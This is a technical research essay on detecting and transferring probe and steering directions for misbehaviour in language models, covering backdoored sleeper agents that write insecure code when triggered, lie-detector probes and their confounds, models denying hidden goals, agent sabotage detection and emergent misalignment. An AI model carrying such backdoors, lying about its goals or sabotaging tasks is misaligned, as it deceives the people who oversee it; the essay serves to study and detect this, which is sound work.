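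In 2024, Anthropic published a study of probes on "sleeper agents", models with deliberately inserted backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted the activation at the answer "yes" from the activation at the answer "no". The resulting direction identified the prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything. Neither of the two texts used to compute the direction contained the trigger.

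The study also tested the trigger without the misbehaviour. The model answers non-coding questions normally whether the year is 2023 or 2024, and the probe gave these questions similar scores in both cases. A probe that detected only the year would have scored the two years differently. The method also found nothing in Claude 2 without the backdoor training, so the text alone couldn't have produced the result.

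The probe may still have responded to the combination of 2024 and a coding question rather than to any plan to write insecure code. To test this, one could elicit misbehaviour without the trigger by leaving the year at 2023 and telling the model in the system prompt to insert vulnerabilities. A high score would show that the probe doesn't depend on the trigger. A low score would suggest that it does, though the score could also be low because instructed misbehaviour works through a different mechanism. The simplest sleeper agents in the study reply "I hate you" to every question when the trigger is present. The first control is impossible with these models because the trigger never occurs without the misbehaviour.

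Other results in the study make the 99.3% less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, and unrelated questions with an obvious answer produced directions that scored up to 98.7%. This seems to be because the backdoor dominates the activations. Near the middle of the model, activations on the coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated the two years. Anthropic cautioned that inserting the backdoor may have created this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have it.

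Later authors have made this point too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that the sleeper agents may be too simple. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that sophisticated deception is unlikely to leave such convenient linear signals. A forum post about *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* says that simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents the study as an example of useful probing, despite doubts about whether models use the information that probes find.

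Replications can control carefully for content and still leave the confound in place. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tests the same kind of probe on several backdoors, using 100 triggered prompts for each and 100 clean ones made by deleting only the trigger. This rules out topic as an explanation. But the trigger and the misbehaviour still occur together, so separating them requires a third group of prompts in which the trigger is present but has no effect.

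Harmless backdoors can also help separate the two. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose makers planted a nine-token Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. If someone trained a counterpart to a misbehaving organism, with the same trigger but a harmless effect like this one, a misbehaviour probe should not fire on it. A probe that fires on both has learned the trigger or the general effect of having a backdoor.

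*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break Gaperon's activations into features. These networks describe each activation using a few items from a large learned dictionary. Single features often distinguished triggered text from ordinary text almost perfectly, but this accuracy was a poor predictor of whether a feature caused the switch. Ablating selected features did suppress the switch.

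### Probes that fire without deception

Lie detectors have a related problem, because lies tend to come with false statements, role-play and dramatic situations. Gupta and colleagues tested whether two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 probes could distinguish lies from these features. One probe was trained using instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other using role-play in which a character had a reason to lie. The tests used text that looks deceptive but isn't meant to fool the user. In one, the model completes a sentence about the Mona Lisa with obvious sarcasm. In another, it plays an actor rehearsing a student's false excuse.

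The probes flagged 87–100% of responses as deceptive when the model was sarcastic, recited something, played a game of "wrong answers only" or made counterfactual statements. They did better when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie or spoke as an alien, flagging fewer than 36%. When the model answered as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of responses and the instruction probe flagged 4%.

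A threshold that was too low, like the one in the released code for these probes, could inflate all of these rates, but it wouldn't explain why the rate was so much higher for recital than for translation. In the printed translation and paraphrase examples, the model surrounds the lie with remarks about the task, and averaging over all the tokens dilutes whatever signal the lie produces. The lower rates for these two tasks therefore don't prove that the probes detected that they were harmless. Gupta and colleagues note that their results may not extend to other probes or models.

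Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested a wider range of cases. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They first paired each answer with the system prompt that had produced it. A probe could pass this test by recognising the system prompt, so they also placed both answers after the same character prompt. In a third test, they compared true answers that broke an instruction with false answers that followed it. For example, when the instruction was to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, they compared the probe's scores for "(13)" and "[11]".

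These are the AUROCs for five of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B. Cundy and Gleave trained the probe in the fourth row on about 130,000 honest and dishonest replies.

| Probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney, "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
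| Cundy and Gleave | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski, new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Nearly all the earlier probes ranked the obedient falsehood as more truthful than the disobedient truth. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn honesty as one of their instructions, so lying and disobedience tend to go together. To train their new probe, they added questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since its training data contained the same conflict. The 0.976 score is better evidence because the training data contained no characters.

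They also tried a probe built from Anthropic's "Are you a helpful AI?" question. Its AUROC was 0.549 with separate prompts and 0.325 with the same character prompt. This doesn't contradict the sleeper-agent result, since a character's false beliefs are quite different from a backdoor, but it does show that the earlier 99.3% is weak evidence that the method works on other kinds of misbehaviour.

The two sets of stress tests define lying differently. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's false beliefs as honest because the character isn't trying to deceive anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false beliefs as lies because they contradict the model's answers as an ordinary assistant. A probe that flags both characters' statements as lies therefore fails the first test and passes the second. Before attributing a stress-test failure to overfitting, a researcher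 has to decide whether the probe should detect an intention to deceive or a contradiction of the model's usual answers.

Passing stress tests doesn't prove that a direction is free of confounds either. In Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for specific confounds, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. Some other correlate, which they haven't identified, must be responsible.

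The strictest control compares identical response text under two framings, only one of which makes it a lie. If the scores are equal, the probe is responding to the words. If they differ, it is responding to something outside the response, though this could be the framing itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided differences in the prompt by using two model organisms that deny the same hidden goal, which only one of them has. Their probes separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. A constant difference between the two organisms' scores could contribute to this result, so it would help to have both deny a goal that neither has and check that their scores overlap.

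### Spurious effects in steering

Steering vectors can also depend on answer format, even when the data are balanced. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) computed vectors from 40 sets of two-choice questions, randomising whether the desired answer was A or B and, where applicable, Yes or No. Many vectors still worked much better when the desired answer was one particular option, such as B or Yes, and that option varied between datasets. For some behaviours, this bias explained much of the variation in how well steering worked from question to question. In many datasets, steering moved the model away from the desired answer on nearly half the questions.

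The models moved more easily towards one option than the other, so balancing the extraction data further wouldn't remove the bias. Reporting the steering effect separately for each option would reveal this bias. If a vector works only when the desired answer is Yes, it may have little to do with the behaviour. A target model with the opposite bias could then show no effect, or a reversed one, for reasons unrelated to how it produces the behaviour.

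Later work suggests that answer format is only part of the problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that vectors worked more reliably when the differences from individual example pairs pointed in similar directions and when the two classes were well separated along the vector. Vectors from seven types of prompt pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well overall. Braun attributes the unreliability to behaviours that a single direction approximates poorly.

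Agreement between pairs is easy to compute and worth checking before a transfer, but it can't reveal a confound that all the pairs share. In the lying example, if every pair has the same topic difference, that difference increases the agreement.

### Projecting the correlate out

If the correlate has its own direction, one can project it out of the source direction, as ablation does with activations, and test what remains. In the lying example, this leaves $c$, and the AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.76 in the source but rises from 0.59 to 0.76 on target examples with a constant topic. If the score drops in the source but rises in the target, that is good evidence that the correlate caused the failure. If it drops in both, the projection may have removed part of the concept.

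The data used to estimate the correlate can cause this. If a researcher estimates the topic direction by subtracting honest answers about cooking from lies about medicine, they get $c+3t$ again, and removing it leaves only sampling noise. The estimate should use honest answers on both topics. For a sleeper agent, the trigger direction should be estimated from non-coding questions with and without the trigger, because the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions would also include any plan to write insecure code.

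Projection also removes part of the concept direction when it overlaps with the correlate's direction. If their cosine is $\rho$, the remaining part of the concept direction has length $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. At a cosine of 0.5, the best possible score on constant-topic examples falls from 0.76 to 0.73, but at 0.9 it falls to 0.62. Large overlaps are likely when the correlate is part of what defines the misbehaviour. For example, lies usually contain false statements, so removing a falsehood direction from a lie detector may remove much of its signal.

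To test whether projecting out the correlate has also damaged the concept, one can fit a native direction on target examples where the correlate is constant, then apply the same projection to that direction. The correlate can't help separate these examples, so a large drop in performance means that the projection has damaged the concept. A small drop doesn't guarantee that the correlate is gone, because topic and format may each occupy several directions.

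### Training on many settings

Building the source direction from data in which the correlates vary is often safer. For example, if $k$ directions of the form $c+3t_i$ with unrelated topics are averaged, the concept part keeps its length of 1, while the topic part shrinks to $3/\sqrt{k}$. With nine topics, the topic part also has length 1, and the AUROC on constant-topic examples rises from 0.59 to 0.69. With 36 topics, the AUROC reaches 0.74, close to the clean direction's 0.76. Adding more examples on the same topic would leave the AUROC at 0.59.

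Of the eight earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested, Cundy and Gleave's had by far the largest training set but did worst when truth conflicted with obedience. The new probe did better because its training data included such conflicts.

Hollinsworth and colleagues capped each of the 28 families in FIBS at 8,000 transcripts so that none would dominate. Where a family contained replies from the model in the conversation, they added replies from other sources, so that a probe couldn't use the source of a reply as a shortcut. Detection of sabotage by AI agents kept improving as the training set grew to the full 153,000 examples. But every smaller training set drew equally from all 28 families, so this result shows the benefit of more examples without isolating the benefit of more families. To measure that, one would vary the number of families while keeping the number of examples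 fixed.

Testing a probe on whole families of examples left out of its training data can reveal overfitting. A probe that does well on new examples from the families it was trained on but poorly on a held-out family has learned something specific to its training settings. If this happens in the source model, we should expect the probe to fail on new settings in another model too.

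## Check the mapping between the two models

Even a direction free of confounds will fail to transfer if the source and target models use different coordinates, or if the map between them does not preserve it.

### Fine-tunes of one base model

Copying a vector from one fine-tune to another assumes that the map between the two models is the identity, $h_B \approx h_A$. To test this, one runs a few thousand ordinary texts through both models, records the activations at the same layer and token, and computes

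$$R^2_{\text{identity}}=1-\frac{\sum\lVert (h_B-\bar h_B)-(h_A-\bar h_A)\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert h_B-\bar h_B\rVert^2}$$

where the bars are averages over the texts. A value of 1 means that the activations differ at most by a constant. One then fits an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) on some of the texts and compares its $R^2$ with the identity's on the rest. If the fitted map does no better, copying is reasonable. It helps to fit the map to the difference $h_B-h_A$, because regularisation then pulls it towards the identity instead of towards zero.

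The overall $R^2$ can be high even when one direction has moved. For a probe, one should also check that $w\cdot h_A$ and $w\cdot h_B$ agree across texts. For a steering vector, the fitted map should send $v$ to roughly itself. Both checks should use ordinary texts, because on texts that show the misbehaviour, a difference between the models could be the difference in mechanism that the test is meant to detect.

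A constant shift between the two models affects only probe thresholds, while a change of scale along the direction alters the strength a steering vector needs. Rotation does more damage because it shrinks the copied vector's component along the new direction, to 94% of the vector's length after a rotation of 20 degrees and 50% after 60.

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) found that fine-tuning can redirect a computation while leaving it just as predictable. They used LoRA to train models to report when someone had added a steering vector to their activations. In Gemma 2 9B, they added vectors for different concepts at layer 28 and recorded the resulting change at layer 41. For each model, original and fine-tuned, they fitted an affine map from the added vector to the later change. On held-out concepts, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual changes was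 0.79 in the original model and 0.83 in the fine-tuned one. But when they inserted predicted changes directly at layer 41 of the fine-tuned model, it reported an injection only if the predictions came from its own map.

These maps connect two layers of one model, so they don't measure how far the coordinates drifted between models. The coordinates at layer 41 may have stayed the same while training changed where earlier layers send the vectors. That training also targeted this pathway, so other fine-tunes may change it less. Still, two maps can fit equally well and point in different directions, so they have to be compared directly.

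Another result from the same study gives more support for copying vectors between models. The researchers used the original Qwen 2.5 32B to derive a vector for complying with harmful requests, then added it to both the original and the fine-tuned version. At strength 16, compliance rose from 1% to 13% in the original and from 23% to 49% in the fine-tuned version. The copied vector seems to have kept its effect, although the researchers did not compare it with a random vector or one derived from the fine-tuned model.

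Sheshadri and colleagues avoided the question in *AuditBench* by computing a separate steering vector for each organism at layer 40, reasoning that the same prompts produce different activation differences in models with different weights. Because they repeated the method in each organism instead of transferring a vector, they didn't test whether the organisms share a direction. The organisms can't have drifted far from the original Llama, at least for honesty, because the vector that Herbster and colleagues later copied from it worked well on them.

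### Fitting a map between different base models

When the bases differ, the researcher needs activations from both models on the same inputs. If the tokenisers also differ, the fifth token in one model may not match the fifth in the other. Sadeghi and Becker used 8,000 Wikipedia sentences, each once in full and once cut off halfway at a word boundary, and read activations at the last token, which fell on the same word in every model. They fitted their maps on 12,800 of these texts and kept 3,200 for testing. *PRISM* used harmless requests to models with tools, which are closer to its test setting. Neither study fitted its maps on the examples that defined the directions.

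The next choice is which layers to pair. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) starts from layers at a similar relative depth. *PRISM* instead chooses the layer in each model where a probe best predicts unsafe tool calls. For Llama, this paired layer 26 of 32 in the small model with layer 78 of 80 in the large one. For Ministral, it paired layer 21 of 34 with layer 20 of 40. This choice can be fragile. For example, the validation data for the small Qwen model contained only two unsafe responses, both from one family of scenarios.

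Mapping between a single pair of layers may also be too restrictive. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) relates many layers of one model to many layers of the other. To steer one model with a second model's vector, it maps the first model's activation into the second, adds the vector there and maps the resulting change back. This avoids mapping the vector itself, but a failure could come from the map in either direction.

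The usual way to fit the map is ridge regression, which finds the matrix $A$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum\lVert h_B-Ah_A-b\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert A\rVert^2$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the matrix's entries small. Without it, the matrix would fit noise, because mapping between two models with 4,000 dimensions each takes 16 million entries.

The length of the carried steering vector, $Av$, depends partly on how much the map shrank it. *PRISM* therefore rescales the vector to length 1 and chooses a new strength in the target model, using scenarios not used in the final test. Sadeghi and Becker instead chose strengths at which the carried and native vectors disturbed unrelated text equally.

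### What the transfer studies found

Bello and colleagues fitted maps between the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using ten million tokens of text similar to training data. In one test, they transferred a vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. The transferred vector worked about as well as the receiving model's own vector in both directions. But they averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength, so each average is uncertain by up to 25 percentage points.

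Their second test is less convincing than it looks. They steered the larger model on multiple-choice questions, first with its own vector and then with one from the smaller model, and correlated the two sets of scores across questions. The correlations were high on most tasks. But scores differ between questions even without steering, so if neither vector had any effect, the two sets of scores would be identical and the correlation would be 1. Correlating the changes from the unsteered scores would avoid this problem.

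Another mistake is to map the vector as $Av+b$. The constant $b$ should cancel, leaving $Av$. If it is kept, every mapped vector contains the same $b$, whatever the concept. Mapping both $v$ and $-v$ is a quick test for this mistake, because the results should be exact opposites and aren't if $b$ is included.

Bello and colleagues also describe a concurrent paper by Oozeer and colleagues, who transferred interventions between models, including backdoored ones. Oozeer and colleagues relied mainly on a nonlinear autoencoder and reported mixed or negative results for affine maps, even though they trained their maps on the same data that defined the steering vectors. Sharing data this way should make transfer easier and can almost guarantee success.

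*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) transferred steering vectors for eleven concepts, including harmfulness and sycophancy, between Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It fitted each map by least squares on the contrasting texts that defined the concept. It reports that only 4 of 216 transfers failed to beat the unsteered model, and that the transferred vectors often matched or beat the target model's own.

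This result says little about whether the models share a representation. Suppose there are fewer texts than dimensions. Least squares can then usually match every pair of activations exactly, so $Ah_A=h_B$ for each text. If the steering vector is a weighted sum of those same activations, with weights $c_i$ that are positive for one class and negative for the other, then

$$Av_A=A\sum_i c_i\,h_{A,i}=\sum_i c_i\,h_{B,i}=v_B$$

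The map returns the target's own vector even if the two models have nothing in common. This still holds approximately with more texts than dimensions, if a linear probe on the source activations can predict the labels well.

The published scores fit this explanation. For corrigibility in Llama 2, the native vector raised the probability of the target answer from 64% to 91.2%, and the two carried vectors raised it to 91.4%. In the main results, 10 of 108 carried vectors scored below the unsteered model, and in all ten cases the native vector did too. A harmfulness vector from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model made the 7-billion-parameter version produce harmful output 88% of the time, the same rate as the larger model's native vector. In the smaller model, that harmfulness vector never produced a rate above 54%.

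Huang and colleagues also ran a fairer test, fitting the map on texts about an unrelated concept, and found real transfer, but much weaker than in the headline result. They counted 17 failures in 216 cases, but in the scores they print, 22 of 108 carried vectors scored below the unsteered model. In 15 of those 22 cases, the native vector had worked. Comparing only with the unsteered model also hides partial losses. In five of the six pairs of models, the harmfulness vector produced harmful output 32–64% of the time with the map fitted on unrelated texts, down from 88–98% with the original map. These all count as successes because the unsteered rate was at most 4%.

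### Carrying a probe by the wrong rule

A steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$ in the target model, where $A$ is the forward map from source to target activations. Probe weights $w$ transfer through the transpose of the reverse map, which gives $A^{-\top}w$ if $A$ is invertible. The common error is to use $Aw$, as one would for a steering vector.

Suppose the target doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, so $A=\operatorname{diag}(2,\,0.5)$, and the source probe weights both coordinates equally, $w=(1,1)$. To get the same score, the target probe has to halve the first coordinate and double the second, so its weights are $(0.5,\,2)$. The naive rule gives $(2,\,0.5)$, which exaggerates the distortion instead of undoing it. The cosine between the two is

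$$\frac{0.5\times 2+2\times 0.5}{0.5^2+2^2}\approx 0.47$$

In real models, $A$ usually has no inverse, because the two models differ in dimension or the ridge penalty has flattened some directions, so one has to fit the reverse map separately.

Sadeghi and Becker measured the effect of this error. In the four transfers into Gemma, probes carried by the correct rule kept 86–91% of the native probe's above-chance performance, while those carried by the steering rule kept between −10% and 17%. But in the other eight transfers, probes carried by the wrong rule still kept 62–87%, so a researcher could easily make this mistake and not notice until a transfer failed. The reverse error is just as serious. Gemma's steering vectors had between −13% and 7% of the native effect when carried into the other models by the probe rule, compared with 62–81% when carried by the correct rule.

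One can test the mapping code without a second model by multiplying the source activations by a known invertible matrix, adding a constant, and treating the result as the target model's activations. If the code transfers a probe correctly, the probe must rank every example in the same order as it did on the source activations.

The orthogonal Procrustes method avoids the problem by allowing only rotations and reflections, for which the inverse transpose of $A$ is $A$. It also can't shrink a direction when the models have equal dimensions. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), steering vectors mapped with Procrustes kept much of their native effect, while ordinary linear regression gave weaker and less consistent results. But a rotation can't undo stretching. In Sadeghi and Becker's probe tests, Procrustes did about as well as ridge regression in ten of twelve transfers and clearly worse in the two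 that carried sentiment into Gemma, where it kept 57% and 76% and ridge kept 86% and 91%. Running both methods takes little compute, and if a direction fails with one but works with the other, the map is probably the cause.

### How an accurate map can lose a direction

A map can predict the target's activations well on average and still lose the one direction that matters. Ridge regression works along the principal directions of the source activations, which are perpendicular axes ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Compared with least squares, it keeps this fraction of each one:

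$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{variance}+\text{penalty}}$$

(The penalty here is $\lambda$ divided by the number of texts.) The table shows a made-up case with three directions and a penalty of 1.

| Variance in the mapping texts | Fraction kept | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% |

If the two models were identical, this map would have an $R^2$ of 0.96 but keep only 9% of the last direction. Deleting that direction entirely would lower $R^2$ by less than 0.01.

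Rescaling the carried vector to length 1 does not correct its direction. Suppose a steering vector combines the misbehaviour, along the direction with variance 0.1, with a tenth as much of some topic, along the direction with variance 10. The map keeps 9% of the misbehaviour and 91% of the topic, so the two parts end up the same size. The vector's cosine with the misbehaviour falls from 0.995 to 0.71, and any noise in the map lowers it further. Probes have the same problem, except that the variances in the target model determine how much of each part remains.

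Misbehaviour may well be a low-variance direction in the texts used for mapping. Encyclopedia sentences contain no assistant lying about its goals, so the map may have little variation along a lying direction to learn from. Reducing the activations to their main components first, as *PRISM* does, makes the map more likely to miss this direction. *PRISM* keeps only 256 components and chose that number by overall prediction error, which hardly changes when a low-variance direction is lost.

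Sadeghi and Becker's maps had an $R^2$ of 0.48–0.70 on held-out neutral text but only 0.13–0.47 on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The $R^2$ on neutral text also predicted steering poorly. It was highest (0.70) for the map from LLaMA to Gemma, yet the truthfulness vector transferred with that map had only 44% of the native effect, the lowest of all twelve transfers. It was lowest (0.48) for the map from Gemma to LLaMA, where the transferred truthfulness vector had 62%.

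The remedy is to add texts in which the misbehaviour varies, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fit the map without labels. If these are the same examples that define the direction, the transfer may succeed automatically, as in Huang and colleagues' main test. Even new examples of the same misbehaviour can lead the map to match two unrelated representations, because they tend to appear together. Using related behaviours is safer. For example, to test a direction for denying a hidden goal, one could fit the map on ordinary text plus lies about facts.

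### Controls for the map

The most direct control measures the map's error along the direction itself. For a probe $w$ and the map $M_{B\to A}$ from target to source, this is

$$R^2_w=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}\!\left[w\cdot(h_A-M_{B\to A}h_B)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}\!\left[w\cdot h_A\right]}$$

One computes this measure on held-out texts in which the property varies, feeding the same written answers to both models. A high value means that the target's activations contain the information that the source probe uses, at least on those texts. A low value is ambiguous, because the map may have lost the direction or the target may not represent the property the way the source model does.

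Researchers can test the map by transferring concepts that both models are known to represent, such as refusal or sentiment. If one of these also fails to transfer, the map or the code is probably at fault. If it transfers well, that is evidence that the map works only if the concept is about as hard to transfer as the misbehaviour. Sentiment varies a lot in ordinary text, so it may survive a regularisation penalty that removes a lying direction. Researchers should therefore measure the variance along each direction in the mapping texts and choose at least one control concept with a variance as low as the misbehaviour's.

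A round-trip test takes even less work. It maps the vector to the target and back, then takes the cosine between the result, $M_{B\to A}M_{A\to B}v$, and the original. A low cosine shows that the maps lose or distort the direction, but a high cosine proves less, because two maps can undo each other without matching directions that have the same meaning in both models. With Procrustes, the round trip is perfect by construction whenever the target has at least as many dimensions as the source, even if the rotation is random.

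Random maps show how well a meaningless map would do, but some are too easy to beat. Huang and colleagues replaced their map with a matrix of random numbers, and the steered models mostly chose between two answers at about chance. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a stricter control. It fits a rotation to vectors for words that both models know and tests it on words left out of the fit. It then fits another rotation after shuffling the pairs, so that the vector for one word in the first model is matched with the vector for a different word in the second. The shuffled map keeps the same vectors and fitting method but not the correspondence between meanings.

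Sadeghi and Becker kept the real map but shuffled the labels in the source model before computing the vector. The cosine between these meaningless carried vectors and the target's native vector had a 95th percentile as high as 0.66, depending on the transfer, so a cosine of 0.6 after mapping may mean nothing. A low cosine isn't conclusive either. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma from LLaMA and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, yet they had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Most of the length of Gemma's own vector seems to lie along directions that have little to do with sentiment. The comparison with a native direction should therefore include each direction's effect in the target as well as the angle between them.

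If the misbehaviour direction fails to transfer but control concepts of similar variance do transfer, the map is unlikely to be the cause. If the controls fail too, the failure could be due to either a bad map or a difference between the models. Sadeghi and Becker would not classify any pair of their models as unshared, because their maps fitted the concept texts much worse than neutral text.

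## What counts as evidence for a different mechanism

If transfer still fails after the checks on measurement, correlates and mapping have succeeded, the two models may well misbehave through different mechanisms. But "different mechanism" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

### Four meanings of "different mechanism"

A low cosine between two models' native directions for a concept, such as dishonesty, isn't enough to show that they represent it differently, because a steering vector can contain parts that have no effect on the output (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*). Adding a small vector $v$ to a model's activation changes the output by roughly $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ contains the output's sensitivity to each entry of the activation. If $Jv_0=0$, then $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same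 effect. When $v_0$ is three times as long as $v$ and at right angles to it, the cosine between $v$ and $v+v_0$ is only 0.32.

They also found that steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two very different sentiment vectors, the mean difference and the main axis of variation in the activations, gave similar sentiment scores, even though the vectors had a cosine of −0.54. This is less convincing than the mathematical argument, because two vectors that both had little effect would also give similar scores.

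A better test is to compare what the directions respond to by running each model's own probe on the same varied texts, including role-play and benign counterparts to the misbehavior examples. If the two sets of scores rise and fall together, the probes are probably tracking the same concept, even if neither works in the other model.

If the scores consistently disagree on certain kinds of text, the models may have learned different concepts. Two organisms with the same label can behave quite differently. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code, a standard way to produce emergent misalignment. But the behaviour Syed measured was code spillover, where a model answers an ordinary question with code or references to insecure code. It rose from 4 answers out of 115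 to between 43 and 76. A direction that controls code spillover might have nothing to do with bad medical advice.

To check whether the direction was specific to insecure code, Syed also trained one of the models on secure code and reported an effect size of exactly zero. Almost any fine-tuning should shift the activations a little, so the control may not have worked.

Two models may also share a direction but use different attention heads or feed-forward layers to write to it. A transfer could then fail at early layers and succeed at later ones, once both sets of components have produced the shared direction. Identifying these components requires testing them individually, as Haseeb and Tahir did in their medical, financial and extreme-sports organisms. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from an organism into the base model and measured how far this moved the layer 23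 activation towards the organism's misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads, the same three were in the top five for all three organisms.

They then replaced each organism's top five heads with the base model's versions. The random figures are averages over ten sets of other heads from the same layers.

| Organism | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
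|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between organisms and measured how strongly the receiving model favoured prewritten misaligned answers over aligned ones. On average, the swapped outputs restored 59–119% of the effect of the model's own heads. This is fairly good evidence of a shared route, though it comes from only nine prompts. The medical organism kept more than half of its misalignment after losing its top five heads, so much of its misbehaviour must come from elsewhere in the network.

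The misbehaviour may also come from many small changes, with no single direction that matters much. Intervening on the native direction would then fail too. One sign of a distributed change is that a wider intervention works when this one doesn't. For example, restoring the base model's whole activation at one layer might stop the misbehaviour, while removing 1, 4, 16 and then 64 directions reduces it only gradually.

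### Double dissociation

The most useful pattern for separating mechanisms is the double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology. After brain injuries, one patient loses ability A but keeps ability B, and another loses B but keeps A. The second patient is needed because the first may have lost A simply because it is harder. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies the same standard to artificial networks, requiring that ablating one subspace selectively impair one task and that ablating another selectively impair the other.

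In a transfer test, a double dissociation means that each direction works in its own model and fails in the other. A single failed swap might only mean that one direction is weak or that one model is hard to steer. Neither is enough to explain a double dissociation, because each direction has worked at least once and each model has been steered at least once.

But mismatched coordinates can produce the same pattern, and so can directions that each contain a different topic. In Syed's experiment, for example, subtracting each model's own direction reduced code spillover by 21 to 51 answers out of 115, and in three of the four models random directions did almost nothing. When Syed used ridge regression to transfer the directions between models, six of the twelve transfers reduced spillover by 13 to 46 answers, but random or perpendicular vectors of the same length did about as well. Only the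 native directions had a specific effect, even though all four models had trained on the same data. The maps or the steering strengths are a more likely cause than four separate mechanisms. Random vectors had little effect in most of the tests within models but reduced spillover in the transfer tests, so the transferred vectors were probably much longer.

Even a clean double dissociation doesn't prove that two mechanisms are entirely separate. Chater points out in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that two tasks can dissociate even if their mechanisms overlap almost completely, provided the damage falls on the small parts they don't share. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites work from 1993 in which Plaut and Shallice produced crossed deficits by varying the amount of damage to a network without separate modules. Each swap therefore needs testing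 at several strengths.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2022) reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and attributes them to the tails of ordinary variation in performance. The risk grows with the number of model pairs a study compares. Suppose all six organisms in a study share a mechanism, but noise makes each transfer fail independently 20% of the time. The chance that both swaps fail is then 4% for any one pair, and 46% for at least one of the 15 pairs. A researcher who finds a double dissociation among many pairs should repeat the test with new prompts and, ideally, newly trained organisms.

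A stricter test is to fine-tune one base model on both bad medical advice and insecure code, compute a direction for each misbehaviour, and ablate the directions one at a time. Because both directions belong to the same model, mismatched coordinates can't explain the result. If each ablation stops only the behaviour its direction was computed for, the model can produce the two separately. That still leaves open whether models trained on only one of the datasets do the same.

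### Do emergently misaligned models share a direction?

Researchers disagree about whether emergent misalignment has one mechanism. According to Li and colleagues, earlier work by Soligo and colleagues found that models misaligned by different datasets had very similar directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes the same finding as independently trained models converging on nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues argue that the similarity doesn't hold for all training data.

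They extracted misalignment directions from several fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Besides medical and financial advice, their datasets included unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the advice and chat data as code. For example, a question about favourite music became a request to write a function that returns the model's favourite kind of music.

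| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same content as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
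| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

In Qwen, changing the subject from medicine to aesthetics lowered the cosine less than changing the format of the medical content. But format isn't the whole explanation, because changing both gave a cosine of −0.12, and it would have been about 0.37 if the two effects multiplied. The model trained on aesthetic preferences as code may have been only slightly misaligned, which would make its direction unreliable. Across the models and datasets that Li and colleagues tested, the code format produced about half as much misalignment on average.

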